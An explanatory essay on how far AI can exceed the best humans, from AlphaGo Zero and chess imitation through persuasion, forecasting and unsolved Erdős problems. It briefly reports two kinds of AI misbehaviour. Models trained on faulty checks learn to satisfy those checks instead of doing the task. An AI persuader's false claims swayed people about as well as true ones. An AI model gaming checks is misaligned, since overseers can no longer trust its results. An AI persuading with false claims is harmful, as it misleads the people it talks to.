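The network trained on human games was stronger at first. It was also better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games. After 72 hours of training, it matched the human move in 60.4% of test positions, a record at the time. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours.

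A network that copies human moves gets no sign that a popular move is bad. AlphaGo Zero instead learned from its own search, which stayed much stronger than the network alone. Even after 40 days of training, the network without search was rated 3,055, more than 2,100 points below the full program. Some of AlphaGo Zero's advantage may also have come from having more data, because self-play kept producing new games while the set of human games was fixed.

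In another DeepMind experiment, merging AlphaGo's two networks into one made the program much stronger but slightly worse at predicting professional moves.

The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), said programs based on reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. That is true when the comparison is with programs that learn only from people, but starting with human games did no obvious harm to AlphaGo Master, which continued with self-play and became superhuman. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master, but Master also used handwritten descriptions of the board, so their match doesn't show whether the human games held it back.

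### How a model can outplay the players it copies

Even without self-play, a model trained to imitate players can be better than every player it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models on games from the website Lichess, limiting each to players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without seeing a board or being given the rules.

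The models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only when Zhang and colleagues made them choose the most probable move almost every time. When the models picked moves in proportion to their probabilities, they played no better than the people in their data.

Suppose a position has one good move, which each player finds 40% of the time. Otherwise they make various mistakes, each at most 15% of the time. A model that plays each move as often as the players do also finds the good move 40% of the time. A model that always plays their most common move finds it every time.

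The gains came mostly from a few positions. Choosing the most probable move raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and a majority vote avoids many of those blunders.

The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data had too little variety. A player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Players' choices in common positions did vary less in the data with higher rating limits. But none of the three models got much above 1500, so the models themselves may also have limited performance. They played without seeing the board and lost a game if they failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

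Voting can't correct an error that most players share. Top Go professionals seem to have shared many such errors, since their play improved sharply once programs showed them better moves. Zhang and colleagues likewise say their results show errors being removed but offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

### Language models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human text. Many people wrote that text, so the model can learn more facts than any one of them knows. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) considers ways to remove some of a model's knowledge and weaken its short-term memory, so that it predicts words as an ordinary reader would. Beating ordinary readers at predicting text is weak evidence that a model could surpass the best mathematicians by copying human text.

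David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that progress probably can't keep depending on human data. They say that models have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve them, and that this data can't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs. They also say progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no figures.

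Their best example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which they call the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a system that checks each proof mechanically, so nobody had to mark them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, accepts much of this but thinks human data is a useful first stage. He compares it to fossil fuels, which people needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. He says language models reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad through reinforcement learning, but couldn't have done so from scratch. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal, so that result alone doesn't show that a model has passed the best humans.

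Patel offers no experiment for the claim about starting from scratch, but a simpler game shows why it is plausible. According to *Reinforcement learning*, a page about a program for the online war game Generals.io, a program moving at random on a full-size board almost never captures the enemy general, so it almost never gets the reward it needs to learn. The developers instead started it with about 9 million moves from 16,320 games between strong players. Go doesn't have this problem, because even a game of random moves has a winner. Language models are closer to Generals.io, because a random string of words almost never proves a theorem.

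The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar point in an essay reposted by MarketNews, where he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". Pretraining gives a model a starting point, as evolution does for an animal, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards.

Silver, Sutton and their critics disagree mainly about how training should begin. Patel doesn't claim that copying alone would take models far beyond people, and Silver and Sutton's own example began with human proofs. Silver and Sutton have also backed their view with new companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Sutton's Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn from their own experience.

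A harder question is how many tasks have answers that a machine can check. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People still have to choose each skill and write its checks, and many of the checks in the coding test SWE-bench Pro were wrong. A model trained on tasks with faulty checks would learn to satisfy those checks.

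Learning from a final result is also slow. Patel points out that a model may write tens of thousands of words and learn only whether it succeeded. KataGo eased this problem in Go by also learning to predict who would own each point on the board. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, says that although rewards for checkable results have already produced agents that can work through long tasks, agents will also learn by asking questions and receiving instruction.

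### When people grade the answers

When answers can't be checked automatically, developers often have people choose the better of two, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Silver and Sutton argue that this usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling", because a model can't discover a strategy that its graders undervalue. They don't report an experiment that measures the effect.

There is indirect evidence for it. In DeepMind's comparison, the network that agreed more with professionals played worse, so a judge who preferred professional-looking moves would have chosen the weaker one. Draughts masters misjudged one position for 97 years. Regan's chess-grading program marks down some good moves by players stronger than itself.

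None of these cases tests whether people can tell which of two superhuman answers is better. Chess would be a good place to find out. Researchers could show grandmasters pairs of moves from an old and a new version of Stockfish, without letting them consult an engine, and count how often they prefer the move that a much longer search supports.

The effect would depend on what kind of mistakes the graders make. If they choose the better answer only slightly more than half the time, developers can still learn from them by collecting more comparisons. The table shows roughly how many comparisons are needed to distinguish a preference for the better system from chance, with a 5% risk of error.

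| How often graders choose the better answer | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 8 |
| 55% | 270 |
| 51% | 6,700 |

When graders' skill fades in this way, progress takes more verdicts but doesn't stop. Extra verdicts can't correct a misconception that most graders share, so Silver and Sutton's argument for a ceiling is most convincing for errors of that kind.

Graders can also improve, as backgammon experts did after watching TD-Gammon. People can often check a proof they couldn't have found, though careful checking takes time.

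Silver and Sutton propose rewarding an AI based on the results of its actions, rather than an expert's prediction of those results. A cake recipe, for example, would be judged by someone who has eaten the cake, not by an expert who has only read the recipe. Similarly, a health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a program that designs materials could learn from the measured strength of those materials.

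Learning from results helps only if people can say which results they want. Quanta Magazine (2018) contrasts AlphaZero, which only had to get a good result in each game, with a self-driving car, which must arrive promptly, obey the law and give human life its proper weight. No rulebook combines these into one number. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users adjust the reward through feedback, which brings human judgement back in. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that future systems may resemble MuZero, DeepMind's program that learned games without knowing their rules, more than language models. But he strongly disputes that anyone knows how to make such a system follow human wishes.

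### When the sponsor leaves

IBM retired Deep Blue after it beat Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after it beat Ke Jie in 2017. Beating the champion had been the goal of both projects, so the companies had less reason to continue.

Progress in computer chess hardly slowed after programs passed the best humans. Several companies already sold chess programs for home computers and kept improving them, and from 2013 volunteers tested changes to Stockfish on their own machines. Progress in Go depended more on one company, DeepMind, which published its methods but not its programs, so others had to rebuild them. Around 2020, David Wu thought KataGo was probably close to AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's program from January 2017. That suggests a delay of about three years, although nobody could play the two programs against each other.

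Rebuilding was possible because it became much cheaper. The AI researcher Eric Jang told Patel in 2026 that work that once took DeepMind a team of scientists and millions of dollars now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing power. He attributes the drop to KataGo's cheaper training and AI coding tools.

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, give a way to think about costlier fields. They count data, expert knowledge, human labour and development time as costs alongside computing power, and separate the cost of creating a system from the cost of each use:

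average cost per use = cost of creating the system / number of uses + cost of each use

Chess and Go programs have many users, copies cost almost nothing, and the work of improving them splits into separate games that volunteers can run at home. Training a large language model usually takes thousands of chips working closely together, and improving a drug-binding predictor takes laboratory measurements, each of which costs money. Hobbyists probably couldn't take over either job if the main sponsors left.

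However, these fields depend less on competing with people. A drug company gains from a more accurate prediction whether or not chemists could have made it, so AI passing the best humans gives it no reason to stop funding the work. The fields most at risk of losing funding are expensive ones where the main reward is publicity from beating people.

### Where each limit applies

| Field | Source of learning beyond human examples | What decides which system is better | Who could keep paying |
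|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Self-play | The result of the game | Volunteers and small sponsors |
| Formal proofs and code | The program's own attempts | A proof checker or software tests | AI companies |
| Drug binding | New measurements | Experiments, within their error | Drug companies and public funders |
| Advice, essays and research plans | People's verdicts, or results that arrive later | Mostly people | AI companies |

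The evidence is strongest for the limit from human teachers, but that limit applies mainly to systems that learn only from human examples. In the first three rows, a system can get past it by learning from results. Human judgement is most likely to hold back progress in the last row, though no experiment described here has measured by how much. For effort, the evidence is one delay in Go and almost no delay in chess, and newcomers in both fields had the means to start again.

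## Is there as much room above the best humans outside games?

Some tasks outside games have a lot of room above the best humans, and others may have almost none. AI systems now change people's opinions in text conversations more than debate champions do, mainly because they write faster. In forecasting, they match the best people but haven't clearly passed them. Mathematics probably has much more room, because people have tried and failed to solve many problems, and AI systems have started to solve a few of them.

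### Two views of the human level

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that probably won't slow down at "Humanville Station". Limits on human thought, such as the speed of nerve signals and the size of the skull, don't apply to computers. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that people think of a village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale of intelligence, but that they would be almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds.

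The second argument doesn't fit every task. Chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to Kasparov's (Grace 2015, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*), so the range between ordinary and exceptional players was wide. But the width of the human range is weak evidence of how much room lies above it.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for AI systems that surpass humans, and see no fundamental obstacle that would limit current methods to human ability. They say that just automating what people already do, at much greater scale and speed, could produce results beyond anything people achieve. AI systems could also learn from data that people have no natural feel for, as AlphaFold did with proteins. That AI will surpass humans is a planning assumption, and they don't estimate how far ahead a system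 could get at any particular task.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they doubt that this will improve the results of most real tasks much. People lose to machines at chess because they calculate too slowly, and few other tasks need long, fast calculations. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest. In many other tasks the outcome depends partly on chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the best possible result.

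Another comparison is between AI and people who use AI tools. By that measure, AI has no lead until people no longer improve on what the tools do alone, as happened in correspondence chess.

Both views can be right about the same task, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain why human ability stops where it does, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask how much extra ability improves results. For example, a machine could reason far better than any person and still guess a coin toss correctly only half the time.

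Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They left open how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. If there is nothing special about the human level, AI should pass the best people at both tasks and keep improving.

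### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

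The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
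| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best online workers from a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment. The other rows use the AI's average over three experiments, about 13 points. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

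Coaching helped the debaters much less than studying programs' moves seems to have helped Go professionals. They spent eight hours with a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have said at any point. They gained about one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI's lead came from its speed. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across all the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. The number of accurate claims predicted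 it less well, so a false claim seems to have worked about as well as a true one.

At human speed, the best debaters were about as persuasive as the AI. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is the main human weakness. But they also thought speed rarely matters outside tasks like chess, and here it added four points. An AI could probably be somewhat more persuasive still. Tripling the number of claims added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 per doubling. At that rate, another 2.6 points would take about 75 claims in one conversation, and few people would read them all.

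In the fourth experiment, people talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, then chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about persuasion and forecasting as already false or soon to be. That goes too far for persuasion, because nobody in these experiments did anything clearly against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily, and the same objection applies to a £1 bonus. But the results contradict the broader claim that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, at least by text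 and over a few minutes.

Most of the effect also faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, a median of 10 months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's 1.5-point lead was small but unlikely to be due to chance. In the charity experiment, neither the AI's effect nor the humans' was detectable after four and a half months. The researchers add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than their human persuaders, and that persuasion between friends might work differently.

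### Forecasting against professionals

Chance limits forecasting in a way that simple arithmetic can show. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where p is the true probability, plus the square of the gap between p and the forecast. The first part would remain even if the forecaster knew p. If p is 0.9 and the forecaster says 0.85, the expected score is 0.09 + 0.0025, or 0.0925, so a perfect forecaster would do less than 3% better. It would take about 400 such questions to tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error.

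Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare AI forecasters ("bots") with a team of ten professionals. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them, then combines each team's forecasts into one. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions, on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and company share listings. The table gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would mean equal accuracy.

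| Tournament | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. By summer, only four did (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

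These tournaments are too small to show who is ahead. The spring result had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, and the margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of questions. To detect a true lead of one point, Metaculus would need about 1,300 shared questions, or 13 tournaments of the same size. If the questions are too unpredictable for anyone to build more than a small lead, the bots could pass the professionals years before anyone could prove it.

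### Superforecasters, market prices and cups

In forecasting, the best-known human benchmark is the superforecasters, people with outstanding tournament records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's own test. A system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction platforms, where people bet or forecast on events. On questions generated from data series such as share prices, 17 entries ranked above them in early results. The institute said the evidence fits parity better than a clear AI lead.

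Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment also noted that Metaculus's professionals had led the bots "by a large margin" in every tournament. That margin had nearly vanished by the spring and summer of 2026.

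Its objection about copying is harder to answer. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore match the superforecasters on those questions by repeating the price. If the price is about as accurate as anyone can be with public information, these questions can't show much improvement on it.

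Good Judgment says superforecasters beat markets on decisions by the US Federal Reserve. Its example is September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance and market prices implied a little over 90%. The cut happened, but one correct forecast is weak evidence. Even if the market's probability was right, a forecast of 100% would have been correct more than nine times in ten.

AI systems have also won money and a public forecasting contest. On 5 September 2026, an AI became the first to win one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). People had still held second and third place on 20 August (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had written a year earlier that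 language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) counts trading profits as the strongest sign that AI has arrived. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A trader with no edge who paid no fees would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, picked from a very large number of accounts, so the profit alone doesn't rule out luck.

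By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also by Scott Alexander, said that AI equaled or beat top people on ordinary forecasting questions. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because AI hasn't meaningfully outperformed a trained team. But the bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year. If chance sets the limit and trained people are already close to it, the bots' scores should now settle near zero. If the scores rise clearly above zero over the next few tournaments, trained people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

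### Problems that nobody has solved

Any solution to an open mathematical problem goes beyond what people have published, and a test made of open problems has no reference answers that could be wrong. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a test of 68 such problems left by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a system must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

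*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on problems that nobody had solved when Bloom chose them. Each system got one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Mathematicians given 72 hours each would probably do no better than Astra, although nobody has tried the experiment.

The official runs also had a fixed budget, so they don't show the limit of what AI systems can do with more money, more attempts or human help. By 29 October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

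A test on problems with known solutions gave much higher scores. First Proof (2026) set ten research problems with solutions of at most 12 pages, and 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Astra alone solved seven for $36, and a more elaborate system built on the same model solved nine for $1,888. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Astra therefore solved most of the problems that specialists had recently solved with short proofs, but few of those that specialists had been unable to solve. Difficulty varies from problem to problem, so the two scores can't measure how far apart these two groups are.

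Before there were fixed sets of problems, AI companies could choose which successes to report. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that were already published. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results by Astra, with stronger evidence because they came with Lean proofs. But eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reported that the company had also failed to solve other major problems and had not disclosed how many.

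Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem or whether the result matters, so mathematicians must still judge both (SiliconANGLE, 2026). None of the ten results had been peer reviewed at that point. Mathematicians also help Epoch AI sort a separate set of open problems into levels of significance (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

AI systems are better at producing correct proofs than at writing them clearly. First Proof's reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten answers, and even the best system had, on average, a third of its answers marked down.

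### Tests scaled by human working time

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By then the strongest model it had measured, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was at 16 hours or more.

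If a model completes almost every task in the set, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. A chess player who wins every game has no definite Elo rating for the same reason. METR can add longer tasks, but people first have to do them, or at least estimate how long they would take. Having three people each do 50 tasks of 100 hours would take 15,000 hours, about eight years of one person's work.

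Time horizons measure AI systems by how long tasks take skilled people, so they can show AI taking on longer human work but not how far its best results exceed the best human results. More tasks would extend the scale, but a model that finished a 100-hour task would still have done something a skilled person could also do. An unsolved Erdős problem can't be placed on the scale because it has no known human time.

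### What limits each kind of task

Narayanan's slides divide human limits into limits of computation (as in chess), limits of knowledge (as in medical research) and limits of the task itself (as in writing). A more detailed list helps explain the evidence.

| What limits the result | Example | Likely room above the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Forecasting an election | Small once a forecaster has all the public information |
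| Missing information | Explaining a disease | Little from better reasoning alone, more from new data |
| Physical processes | Running a clinical trial | Better choices of what to test, but no faster biology |
| Another person's attention | Persuading a stranger | Moderate, mostly from speed |
| Amount of reasoning | Proving a theorem | Large, with no known upper limit |

Chance and missing information are easy to confuse. An election looks like a coin toss to someone who has seen only the published polls, but less so to someone with better data. The limit on forecasting accuracy therefore rises as forecasters learn more. According to the Hindustan Times, the AI forecasting company Mantic gives its system specialised, paywalled data for this reason. An AI's lead from such data would reflect access as well as skill, and a team of people with the same data might match it.

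Tasks that reward reasoning also differ in how well they suit the human brain. Second Thoughts, an essay series on AI, argues that computers beat people by far more at multiplication than at chess because chess depends partly on recognising strategic patterns, which brains do fairly well, while multiplication only requires carrying out many exact steps. By that reasoning, the most room above the best humans should be in problems that take many precise steps and offer few patterns for intuition to use. Long formal proofs may be one example, though mathematicians also rely on intuition to choose which steps to try.

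Better reasoning can still help with tasks that are also limited by other things. Narayanan and Kapoor say, in a later guide to their argument on the site AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how clever its designer is. But if a better predictor halved the number of drugs that fail in trials, a company would get more working drugs from trials with the same number of patients.
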